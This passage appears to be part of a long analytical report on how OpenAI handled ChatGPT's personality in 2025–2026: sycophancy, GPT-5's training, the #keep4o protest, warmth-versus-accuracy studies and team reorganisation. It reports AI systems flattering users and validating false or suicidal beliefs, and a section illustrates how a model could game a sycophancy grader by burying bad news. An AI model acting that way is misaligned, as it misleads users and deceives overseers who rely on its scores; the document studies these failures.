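The rule's practical effect was less clear. OpenAI set no threshold for how many testers must object, or how strongly, and even a well-designed vibe check works only if testers notice the problem. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that users had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A more subtly sycophantic model might please both users in an A/B test and expert testers. OpenAI conceded that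 its evaluations would not catch everything and that it would sometimes learn about problems from real-world use.

Outsiders also had few ways to check whether OpenAI kept its promises. At the end of July, Georgetown Law observed that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for independent verification.

OpenAI also did not say who would decide that a personality problem was serious enough to block a launch. It placed the new rule in its safety review process and did not name the Model Behavior team in the post. The testers' judgment was supposed to count for more, but OpenAI did not publicly give them a veto.

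## June to August 2025: GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI had to make its next model flatter people less while keeping it pleasant to talk to. In June, Joanne Jang described the sort of warmth she had in mind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, having trained it to avoid sycophancy, and people who had liked GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold.

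### How alive ChatGPT should seem

Jang wrote *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* because more and more people were telling OpenAI that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to "someone". She didn't find this odd, since people name their cars, and she and her mother had recently waved goodbye to a driverless taxi. Unlike a car, ChatGPT replies. It can also recall what a person said earlier and copy their tone, which may feel to somebody lonely like being heard. Jang accepted that this meets a real need, but she worried that if very many people turn to a listener with infinite patience, it may change what they expect of each other and make it easier to withdraw from people who are more demanding.

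She then distinguished ontological consciousness, which is whether a model is in fact conscious, from perceived consciousness, which is how conscious it seems to the person using it. People often confuse the two, but a user who is certain that ChatGPT has no inner life can still become deeply attached to it. Jang thought that science could not resolve the ontological question without clear tests that could disprove a claim of consciousness. Researchers can, however, study perceived consciousness as they study other human reactions. OpenAI would prioritize perceived consciousness because it directly affects users' well-being.

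The distinction matters for design because OpenAI can influence how alive a model seems. Jang wrote that a model deliberately shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness. If so, passing would be better evidence of how the company had trained the model than of any inner life. She did not want to release such a model, so she favored warmth without a pretended inner life. ChatGPT could respond kindly without giving people a false reason to think it needed them. She also wanted it to be clear about its limits "without coming across as cold".

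OpenAI's account on X reposted *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, so readers could reasonably take it as the company's position as well as hers. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* found it thoughtful but objected that people were already feeling intimate with AI, however carefully OpenAI designed its models. Under the essay, a reader who signed as Starling wrote that users understood what ChatGPT was and took part in these relationships knowingly. Starling asked why OpenAI should intervene at all if the models were only mathematics.

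Jang's distinction partly answers this, since a model that seems conscious can affect people whether or not it is conscious. It does not answer Starling's complaint that OpenAI should trust adults to judge their own relationships. That complaint resembles Jang's argument in March about image generation. But somebody has to choose ChatGPT's default personality, and even if users can choose between personalities, the company still decides which ones to offer.

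### A penalty for flattery

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. In ChatGPT it was a group of models with a router that sent each message to one of them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking worked through harder problems before answering. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, the company had used post-training to make both less sycophantic.

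OpenAI took conversations representative of those on ChatGPT and scored the model's responses for sycophancy. It then used the scores as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, so that more sycophantic responses received lower rewards. The company does not say whether people or another model assigned the scores. It was probably a model, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can easily supply.

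This was a change from April, when staff who thought the update felt off could report only an impression of a nearly finished model. With GPT-5, the concern was measured by a score that shaped the model during training. Designing that score could have given the Model Behavior team more influence than the vibe check did. OpenAI does not say who designed the score or chose its weight, so it is unclear how much of that influence the team had.

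OpenAI reported two kinds of result. In offline evaluations, it gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. Lower scores were better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

OpenAI also examined a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less prevalent in gpt-5-main than in the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less prevalent among paying users. In the offline test, the drop between the same two models was 64 percent. Because these results roughly agree, it is less likely that gpt-5-main had improved only on the messages OpenAI chose for the offline test.

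OpenAI did not explain whether 0.145 was an average or the share of replies that failed, and it gave no sample sizes or margins of error. It also did not report how common sycophancy had been in GPT-4o's live traffic. A 69 percent fall would leave about one sycophantic reply in 32 if GPT-4o's rate had been one in ten, or about one in 320 if it had been one in a hundred. With hundreds of millions of users, either rate could mean a great many sycophantic replies.

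The result is also circular, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score and then reported that the score was lower. If it used the same grader, or one with the same instructions, for both training and testing, any errors in the grading affected both. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with thumbs-up ratings in April. Scores from people, or from an outside test not used in training, would have made the GPT-5 results more convincing.

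A fixed set of messages also poorly imitates a person who keeps arguing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models in conversations of five exchanges, with another model playing a user who reacted to each answer. Of the sycophantic failures its grader cited, 94 percent came after the first reply. OpenAI's test messages may have included earlier parts of a conversation, but a scripted user cannot respond to the model's latest disagreement by pressing harder.

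### Flattery that a grader misses

The most serious objection to OpenAI's method is that penalizing visible flattery may teach a model to flatter less visibly. OpenAI described the general problem in its discussion of deception, writing that models may learn to trick fallible graders because doing so earns a high reward.

The invented business-plan example shows how this could happen. With all three changes in place, the candid reply scored 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14. Suppose a third reply scores 1.12. It praises the plan's ambition at length and mentions near the end that the costs may need another look. Suppose OpenAI then subtracts 0.2 times a sycophancy score from each total, using a grader that detects gushing but not misplaced emphasis.

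| Reply | Score before the penalty | Sycophancy score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.10 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| Openly flattering | 1.14 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Subtly flattering | 1.12 | 0.1 | 1.10 |

The penalty stops the open flattery, but the model now learns to put the bad news where it is easy to miss instead of at the start. The winning reply's sycophancy score drops from 0.8 to 0.1, so anyone who looks only at that score will think the problem is nearly gone.

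No published evidence shows that GPT-5 learned to do this, and training with a grader that accounted for emphasis would make it less likely. Pulipaka and colleagues released a test that fails a reply if it opens by approving a draft and hides a decisive objection among minor edits. They intend the test for checking finished models and advise against using its grader as a reward in training. A model trained that way would learn to satisfy the rules as the grader applies them, which could diverge from the behavior the rules describe.

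OpenAI reported no measure of coldness alongside its sycophancy scores, so a reply that corrected a distressed user coldly could score as well as one that did so kindly. The company also had no scores to publish on emotional dependency, the main subject of Jang's essay. It said that it was still researching the problem, that such cases appeared to be rare, and that it was asking clinicians and specialists in human-computer interaction to comment on its definitions and tests.

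### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users objected under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, these users described GPT-4o as a companion, a source of emotional support, or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold," "robotic," and "soulless."

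Altman said on August 8 that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users. He also acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. Free users did not get the choice, and GPT-5 remained the default. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* therefore overstates the reversal when it describes GPT-4o as restored "as the default for paying users".

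Users had reasons to protest besides wanting a friendlier chatbot. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 social media posts and found that some people had built GPT-4o into their professional work, so replacing it disrupted routines they relied on. Others had formed a strong attachment to it as a unique companion. Lai's statistical analysis also indicated that OpenAI had turned separate grievances into a collective protest about rights by taking away users' choice of model. One user thanked the company for bringing GPT-4o back, while another had a Teams account and could not access it.

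*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern when it sorted the movement's posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 8,548 posts, or 14.89 percent of those the researchers could classify, which implies a total of about 57,400. Slightly more, 8,787, were about OpenAI's response and whether people trusted the company, and another 6,262 were about petitions and other collective action. The protesters therefore wrote about OpenAI's conduct at least as often as about their experiences with the model.

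Both studies sampled people who were already talking about the dispute, so the results can explain why the protesters were angry but can't show what proportion of ChatGPT's users found GPT-5 cold. In August, as in April, OpenAI heard most clearly from people who cared a lot about the model's manner, but this time many of them wanted the old manner back.

OpenAI could have expected some of these complaints from its March survey, in which heavy users had reported some distress over changes to ChatGPT's personality. The company still introduced a new personality and removed the old one on the same day. If it had kept GPT-4o available for a time, it could have seen how many people preferred the older model.

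*Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on attachment to AI companions supports reading the protest as grief over a model's replacement, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This reading fits the users Lai describes as attached to a companion, but not those whose work the replacement had disrupted. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. On this view, a strong protest could be a sign of unhealthy dependence. But people also protest when they lose something that was good for them, so OpenAI could not tell from the strength of the protest alone whether GPT-4o had been harming or helping its users.

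### The August update

Altman said on August 12 that OpenAI was working on a warmer personality for GPT-5 that would not be as annoying as GPT-4o's. The company announced the change on August 15, eight days after the launch, and said users had found GPT-5 too formal. The differences were small. ChatGPT would now make brief remarks such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said these were not flattery and that it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests, but it did not publish the scores with the announcement.

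Whether "Good question" is flattery depends on the question. It can encourage someone who has noticed a real difficulty, but a teacher who says it to every pupil soon conveys only that she wants to be liked. An evaluation for false agreement or extravagant praise might miss such a small compliment, even if the model gave it indiscriminately. OpenAI's assurance could therefore be true even if the habit it had just trained away had slightly returned.

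Altman also said the company needed to let people customize ChatGPT's personality more, something OpenAI had first promised after the April rollback. Customization would make it easier to satisfy both users who want a brisk assistant and users who want a friend, but it would do less to settle what the model should tell either group about a bad business plan.

The dispute over GPT-4o became much graver on August 26, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself on April 11. They alleged that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI rushed the model's release and designed it in ways that encouraged psychological dependence. No court had yet ruled on these claims. Adam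 died almost two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

OpenAI's August update rested on the assumption that a model could become warmer without becoming less candid. In July, before GPT-5's release, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had already cast doubt on this with an experiment, published as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). Nature published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

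The researchers started with 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 conversations that users had shared. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to be warmer while preserving its meaning and facts, then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies. The models included GPT-4o and a version of Meta's Llama, which was the smallest, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

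The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas. The increases ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.43 points. That is below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract but still substantial, because the original models were wrong on only 4 to 35 percent of the questions.

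The gap grew in the situations that had troubled people about GPT-4o. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users included a wrong answer with the question, the difference was 11 points, or 12.1 if they expressed emotion as well. In an example from the paper, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one responds with sympathy and tells him he is right.

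Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Shorter replies explained little of the difference, since the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

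Telling a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, which matches OpenAI's experience with system prompts. The downsides of a warmth update may therefore depend on whether a company makes it through prompting or training.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the earlier experiment needed another comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it. One version of each learned from the unaltered replies and another from warm rewrites. On three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

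| Model | Test | Original | Unaltered replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common falsehoods | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | General knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | Common falsehoods | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | General knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | Medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Common falsehoods | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| | General knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |
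| | Medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over the nine rows, training on unaltered replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Warmth did no additional damage overall, although it lowered general knowledge scores by a further 4 points for Llama and Qwen. Shi and colleagues conclude that scores fell mainly because the training data consisted of long conversations, while the tests were mostly single questions.

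The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. The cold-style comparison used models with 32 billion parameters or more, plus GPT-4o, while the later experiment used small models and much more training data. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this sort, which would hide a separate effect of warmth. The cold-style comparison may also have changed more than warmth, since concise and direct replies could help a model answer correctly. The obvious next experiment would be to run both comparisons on a large model, which neither group did.

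Shi and colleagues are also less convincing on sycophancy than on factual accuracy. In their main sycophancy test, the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7 percent of the time, which left so little room for it to get worse that the test could hardly have detected any harm from warmth.

Another of their experiments gives some support to the view they criticize. They trained two versions of each model on a smaller dataset built from material closer to the tests. One version was warm throughout, and the other suited its tone to the situation: direct for mathematics, firm where the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model stands by its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of all three models did worse than the originals, with Llama's honesty score falling from 0.50 to 0.27. The versions with a varied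 tone all did better than the uniformly warm ones, and Qwen's also beat its original, scoring 0.51 against 0.31.

These results suggest that how warm a model is matters less than when it is warm. The same researchers found something similar with prompts. Telling GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to be warm in every answer cut its general-knowledge score from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. Telling it to save warmth for emotional matters and answer factual questions directly gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried.

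OpenAI shapes a model's behavior with reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, so the most relevant comparison may be an experiment that rewards empathy directly. Shi and colleagues ran one, on a single model with 7 billion parameters. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs, and it resisted users' opinions slightly less often. One run on a small model is weak evidence about a system like GPT-5, but it is a reason to reward accuracy and candor alongside empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar.

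Training or prompting a model to be accurate rather than flattering can produce the coldness that GPT-5's critics described. Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy and coldness separately. A model failed on sycophancy if, for example, it dropped a sound judgment because the user insisted. It failed on coldness if it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings, or overrode the user's choices. Under an ordinary system prompt, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in the fall of 2026, failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios but only 0.9 percent of the coldness scenarios. When the researchers told it to put accuracy first, the sycophancy rate fell to 3.1 percent and the coldness rate rose to 15.5 percent. Coldness increased in all eight models tested, five of them by a statistically significant amount. A company that measured only sycophancy would have seen an improvement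 in every model.

The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for firm judgments and attention to the user's feelings. With it, Astra's sycophancy rate was 8.2 percent, and none of the four models they tested became colder. They had adjusted the wording by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests or to ordinary users. It is still good evidence that a model can give up much of its flattery without becoming cold if its developers measure both.

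## August and September 2025: the Model Behavior team joins post-training

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team would join the larger post-training group. The team's roughly 14 researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, who led post-training. TechCrunch saw the memo and reported it in early September, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left the team to start a research unit within OpenAI called OAI Labs.

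According to TechBriefly's account of the TechCrunch report, the team had contributed to every OpenAI model since GPT-4. It had tried to reduce sycophancy and had worked on political bias in the models' answers and on OpenAI's position on AI consciousness. It is unclear whether all of this work moved with the researchers.

### The reason OpenAI gave

Chen explained the move by saying it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. TechBriefly says he also believes a model's personality is now a critical factor in its development, but this may be a journalist's interpretation. Outsiders know the memo only through TechCrunch's report, so they cannot check its wording.

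Researchers who share a manager with the people training a model may hear about a new reward signal sooner and be able to try it themselves. But bringing their work "closer" does not by itself give them new authority over which signals OpenAI uses or which models it releases.

KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs* says the timing of the move was not random and connects it with the complaints about GPT-5. This is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI spent much of August responding to those complaints. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and the reports date the memo only to August, so Chen may have planned or even announced the move before anyone complained. TechBriefly's article on the move also discusses the Raine family's lawsuit of August 26, but Chen may have planned or announced the move before that too.

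The move came after the failed April update, but the commitments OpenAI made following that update concerned tests and launch rules, not how its teams were organized. In their reported comments, neither Chen nor the spokesperson attributed the move to the April update, GPT-5 or the lawsuit.

Jang's own plans could also explain the merger. If she had already decided to start OAI Labs, Chen needed a new manager for her researchers, and Schwarzer's group did the most closely related work. Or Chen may have decided on the merger first, prompting Jang to look for something new. OpenAI's *Software Engineer* (2025), a job listing for the Model Behavior team, is dated August 7, so the company was apparently still recruiting for the team by name on the day it released GPT-5. This is only weak evidence that the merger was planned later, because companies often leave vacancies open during a reorganization.

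### OAI Labs

Jang announced on X that she was leaving the team to "begin something new at OpenAI". Some write-ups wrongly reported that she was leaving the company, which she did not do until April 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, from July 2026, lists her among those who left that year. It still calls her the model behavior lead, a job she had given up months earlier, so readers could easily confuse the two events.

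She became general manager of OAI Labs, reporting to Chen, and told TechCrunch that it would be responsible for "inventing and prototyping new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI". In a September 5 post included in Crypto News Navigator's *OpenAI reorganizes teams, merging Model Behavior with Post Training*, she described the unit as part of Chen's organization "for now".

An interface in this sense is the way a person gives work to a model and gets something back. In ChatGPT, it is a conversation. Jang wanted to move beyond chat, which she said people now associate more with companionship. She also wanted to move beyond agents, AI systems that emphasize autonomy and carry out tasks with little supervision. She thought of AI systems as instruments for thinking, making, playing, doing, learning and connecting. A piano is roughly this kind of instrument, since the pianist uses it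 to make music herself rather than talking to it or having it play for her.

This fits the concerns in Jang's June essay, since people might become less attached to a tool that is not presented as someone to talk to. But she did not give this as her reason for starting OAI Labs, and her list of uses included connecting.

The team's work may already have included interfaces. According to a summary on the job site Taro, OpenAI's undated vacancy for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Behavior* mentions creating the next generation of interfaces between people and AI. If the summary is accurate, Jang made one part of her old team's work the whole purpose of a new unit.

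She had no product to show yet. When TechCrunch asked whether she might work with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, on AI hardware, she said she was open to ideas but expected to start with research areas she knew better.

The researchers who worked on ChatGPT's personality immediately lost the leader who had started the Model Spec and explained their decisions in public. She may also have had responsibilities outside the team, since she described her job in her newsletter, *Reservoir Samples*, as including policy. Reports about the memo mention only the Model Behavior team, so it is unclear who took over any policy work.

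### What the team controlled before and after

OpenAI's recruitment ads from before the move describe a team with broad responsibilities. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, listed on a job site in June 2025, sought a researcher for a small team of "expert tastemakers, designers, PMs [product managers], and researchers" responsible for how the company's models behave. The new researcher would create evaluations "to guide the research organization". The ad called the model the product and the evaluations the model, presumably because researchers work to improve whatever the company measures. On this view, people who write evaluations have considerable influence over training even if they never train a model.

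According to the same ad, the work involved the alignment, training, data, reinforcement learning and post-training teams. Model Behavior was therefore responsible for a result that depended heavily on other teams' work. The ad was also meant to attract applicants, so its claim that one small team was responsible for the models' behavior probably overstates the team's authority.

The team did some training of its own, however. In an undated ad titled *Research Engineer, Model Behavior*, OpenAI sought someone to "own and support experiments that tweak model behavior" and said the team's research combined reinforcement learning with products. Taro's summary also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback and places the team in OpenAI's alignment division, though no other account confirms that placement.

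The best evidence for the later arrangement is a 2026 job listing under post-training, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience*. In it, OpenAI said that the team shaping ChatGPT's default character did so through human data, evaluations, reward models (which predict what score a response deserves) and post-training. Schwarzer's group may not yet have worked this way in September 2025.

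| Power | Before the move | After the move | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the Model Spec | Jang, Schulman and Wolfe wrote the first version | By March 2026, any employee could propose changes, and people from across the company approved the text | Whether the team's former members kept a special role |
| Designing rewards | Model Behavior ran experiments that changed how models behaved | By 2026, personality researchers in post-training worked with reward models | Who chose the signals and set their weights in either period |
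| Building tests | Model Behavior wrote evaluations for the research organization | By 2026, personality researchers in post-training wrote evaluations | Whether anyone outside post-training also tested for sycophancy |
| Vibe checks | Model Behavior did them | Unknown | Who did them and how much they counted |
| Deciding on a launch | Management decided; Model Behavior could object but not block | By November 2026, a model needed a safety review before each new stage | Who could stop a launch because of a model's personality |

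The Model Spec also involved people outside the Model Behavior team. *Collective alignment* (2025), published on August 27, reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the spec, and made changes where they did not. In March 2026, the OpenAI Podcast devoted an episode to the spec, with Jason Wolfe of the alignment team as the guest.

The available sources do not name the people who approved launches before or after the move. The Decoder reported that "management" approved the April update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model had to pass a safety review before it could go from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The process mainly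 addresses dangers such as a model breaking out of the isolated environment in which OpenAI trains it. It is not clear that a reviewer would block a model for flattering users.

Reward design is the area where the move most plausibly increased the researchers' influence. They may already have had some influence there, since they were running training experiments before August.

### The argument for joining post-training

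A model's personality depends on the reward signals used in training and their weights, so people who have views about that personality should work in post-training, where OpenAI chooses both. By the time testers do a vibe check, it is too late for most remedies. If they dislike the finished model, the company can delay it, release it anyway or try to cover the fault with a system prompt. During training, it can lower a reward signal's weight and run the training again.

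An earlier move might have made a difference in April. Working alongside the people who added the thumbs-up reward, the team's researchers could have asked how it affected flattery before HH, the version OpenAI released, won its A/B test. They would have had reason to ask. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

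But if the changes caused the problem in combination, as OpenAI believes, a researcher in the same group could have approved each one for the same reasons everyone else did. To find the problem, the researcher would have needed a way to measure sycophancy and to test the changes together.

OpenAI had no such measure among its checks before release, although writing evaluations was a large part of the Model Behavior team's job. Perhaps the team had not written one, in which case moving it to a different manager would not have produced one. Or the team may have had a useful test that never became part of the launch process, as happened with the company's research on mirroring and emotional reliance. Joining post-training would have helped much more then, because the researchers could have given their test directly to the people training the model. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher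 whom Mowshowitz quotes, hoped the company would now write evaluations for every goal in the Model Spec, which would have helped regardless of where the team was in the company.

Later OpenAI research supports the idea that small decisions in post-training can have large effects on a model's character. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, from June 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to the usual reinforcement learning. The conversations tested traits such as truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge, and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones on sycophancy, deception and mental health. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on tests unrelated to health.

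If so little data can have such broad effects, people who care about personality should want access to this stage of training. The experiment is weaker evidence that they need to belong to the post-training group. OpenAI published it on its alignment page, so the researchers may well have added their data while working on a different team.

GPT-5 offers less support for the move. OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training the model, while Model Behavior was apparently still a separate team. Whoever designed the signal, the company did not need the merger to start building concerns about personality into the rewards, though the merger could make this kind of cooperation easier or more regular.

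### The argument for staying separate

The post-training group makes the models that testers judge in vibe checks. Once the team joined that group, a tester who found a new model too flattering might have to criticize a colleague's work to a manager responsible for finishing it. There is no evidence that Schwarzer discouraged objections, and a manager who cares about quality might welcome them. But he would also have deadlines and good test results to consider. If he and the tester settled the matter privately, the person approving the launch might never hear about it.

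How much this changed depends on whom Jang had reported to, which is not in the accounts of the memo. If she had reported directly to Chen, as she did at OAI Labs, the move put another manager between her researchers and the chief research officer. If her manager had already been closer to post-training, the team may have lost little. The team had never been independent of model development, since OpenAI advertised its jobs under research and its members helped change the models they judged.

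The events of April only weakly support keeping the team separate. Model Behavior was separate then and its members objected, but OpenAI released HH anyway. If the team had been part of post-training, its members might have objected more quietly or not at all, but users would have received the same model.

Their objection was still useful afterward. When OpenAI explained the failure in May, it reported that testers' impressions had disagreed with the A/B tests, and it used that disagreement to justify giving hands-on testing more weight. If the testers and trainers had privately agreed that HH was fine, the company might have learned only that its measurements had missed something, and it would have been harder to see that its own staff had noticed the problem.

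Separation also matters for measurement, even if everyone speaks freely. A group that builds both rewards and tests can easily use one grader for both, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5's sycophancy scores. To avoid this, the group needs precautions, such as having people elsewhere in the company write test conversations that the trainers never see.

A separate test of this kind could have caught the April fault. But OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, even though the Model Behavior team was separate at the time. The team's separation made an independent test possible, but it didn't ensure that anyone would build one or that OpenAI would use it.

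OpenAI's safety work raises the same disagreement over access and independence. When the company merged safety into research in 2026, it argued that the change would give safety a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web. That role is valuable if it includes the power to reject a model or a launch.

### Access without a veto

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake in April was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Mowshowitz went further and argued that the people doing those checks should have a veto. Both criticized how OpenAI weighed the testers' judgment, which a change of manager would not necessarily have addressed.

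Where the team should sit in the organization also depends on whether a veto exists. An objection stops a bad release only if testers notice the fault and speak up, and the person in charge acts on what they say. The chance of stopping the release is the product of the chances of these three steps. The following numbers are invented and based on the assumption that researchers inside post-training notice more faults and get more attention from decision-makers, but object less often.

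| Arrangement | Testers notice | They object | The company acts | Release stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no veto | 80% | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| Inside post-training, no veto | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16% |
| Separate, with a veto | 80% | 90% | 100% | 72% |
| Inside post-training, with a veto | 90% | 60% | 100% | 54% |

If the team has no veto, it does better inside post-training, because the company doesn't act on most of a separate team's objections. A team with a veto does better outside, because the company has to act on every objection and the main danger is that nobody raises one. In this example, people raise fewer objections after joining post-training, so the move helps only if it makes the company more than a third more likely to act on each one.

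The numbers don't account for faults that researchers inside post-training may prevent during training, before there is a bad release to stop. Supporters would expect this to be the main benefit of the move. The numbers also leave out a drawback of the veto: testers could block a good model because they dislike its style.

OpenAI's promise in May to block launches over personality problems gave the testers a rule to cite, whether they worked for Jang or for Schwarzer. It did not give them a veto, since somebody else could still decide that their concerns were not serious enough. The reports of the August memo do not mention the promise or who would be responsible for applying it once the testers and the trainers had the same boss.

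## September 2025 to February 2026: behavior work after the move

In the six months after the Model Behavior team joined post-training, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond more carefully to people in distress, and then made its default manner warmer. It also revised the Model Spec three times and retired GPT-4o. Reporters credited much of the work on distress to a different team, model policy, whose leader was leaving by the end of 2025.

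OpenAI began with a stopgap, a system that would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raine family sued, includes this system and parental controls among the company's plans for the next 120 days. Users who preferred GPT-4o soon noticed that its responses had changed and objected. On September 28, Nick Turley explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models when a message touched on an emotional subject. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Still, people who had kept using GPT-4o for its manner could now get a different model when they raised something personal.

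### The October 3 update

On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5's fast model, which it now called GPT-5 Instant, to recognize signs of distress, calm the conversation and point people to help. According to OpenAI's release notes, Instant now handled such messages as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking, so the company began routing many of them to Instant instead.

OpenAI described the work on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the models' replies or advised on the company's definitions. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how a model should and should not respond. It used them to teach the model and track its performance.

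In one of OpenAI's sample conversations from October, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks them, but adds that it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it. In another, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model answers that nothing in the sky can do this, suggests calming exercises, and recommends talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. In April, GPT-4o had told a user it was proud of them after they claimed to hear radio signals through the walls. OpenAI chose the October samples itself, so they are better evidence of how it wanted the model to behave than of how reliably the model behaved that way.

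### How graders scored the model

OpenAI tested the August 15 and October 3 versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas: psychosis and mania, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and suicide and self-harm. The tests for the first two areas were new. Language models graded the responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the main measure "not_unsafe". A response passes if it contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows, so a score of 0.926 means that 92.6 percent of the responses passed.

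OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model's responses with GPT-4o's, and it estimated how much behavior had improved in real conversations since August 15. OpenAI did not publish the fourth column below, which is calculated from the scores in the second and third.

| Subject | August 15 score | October 3 score | Fall in failures on the automated test | Fall in bad responses, clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o | Estimated fall in real conversations |
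|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% | 42% | 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.77 | 0.91 | 61% | 52% | 65% |

OpenAI's claim that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 percent comes from the last column. These are relative changes, and OpenAI did not say what share of responses had been unsatisfactory in August. The figure for suicide and self-harm also reflects safeguards that the company introduced alongside the new model.

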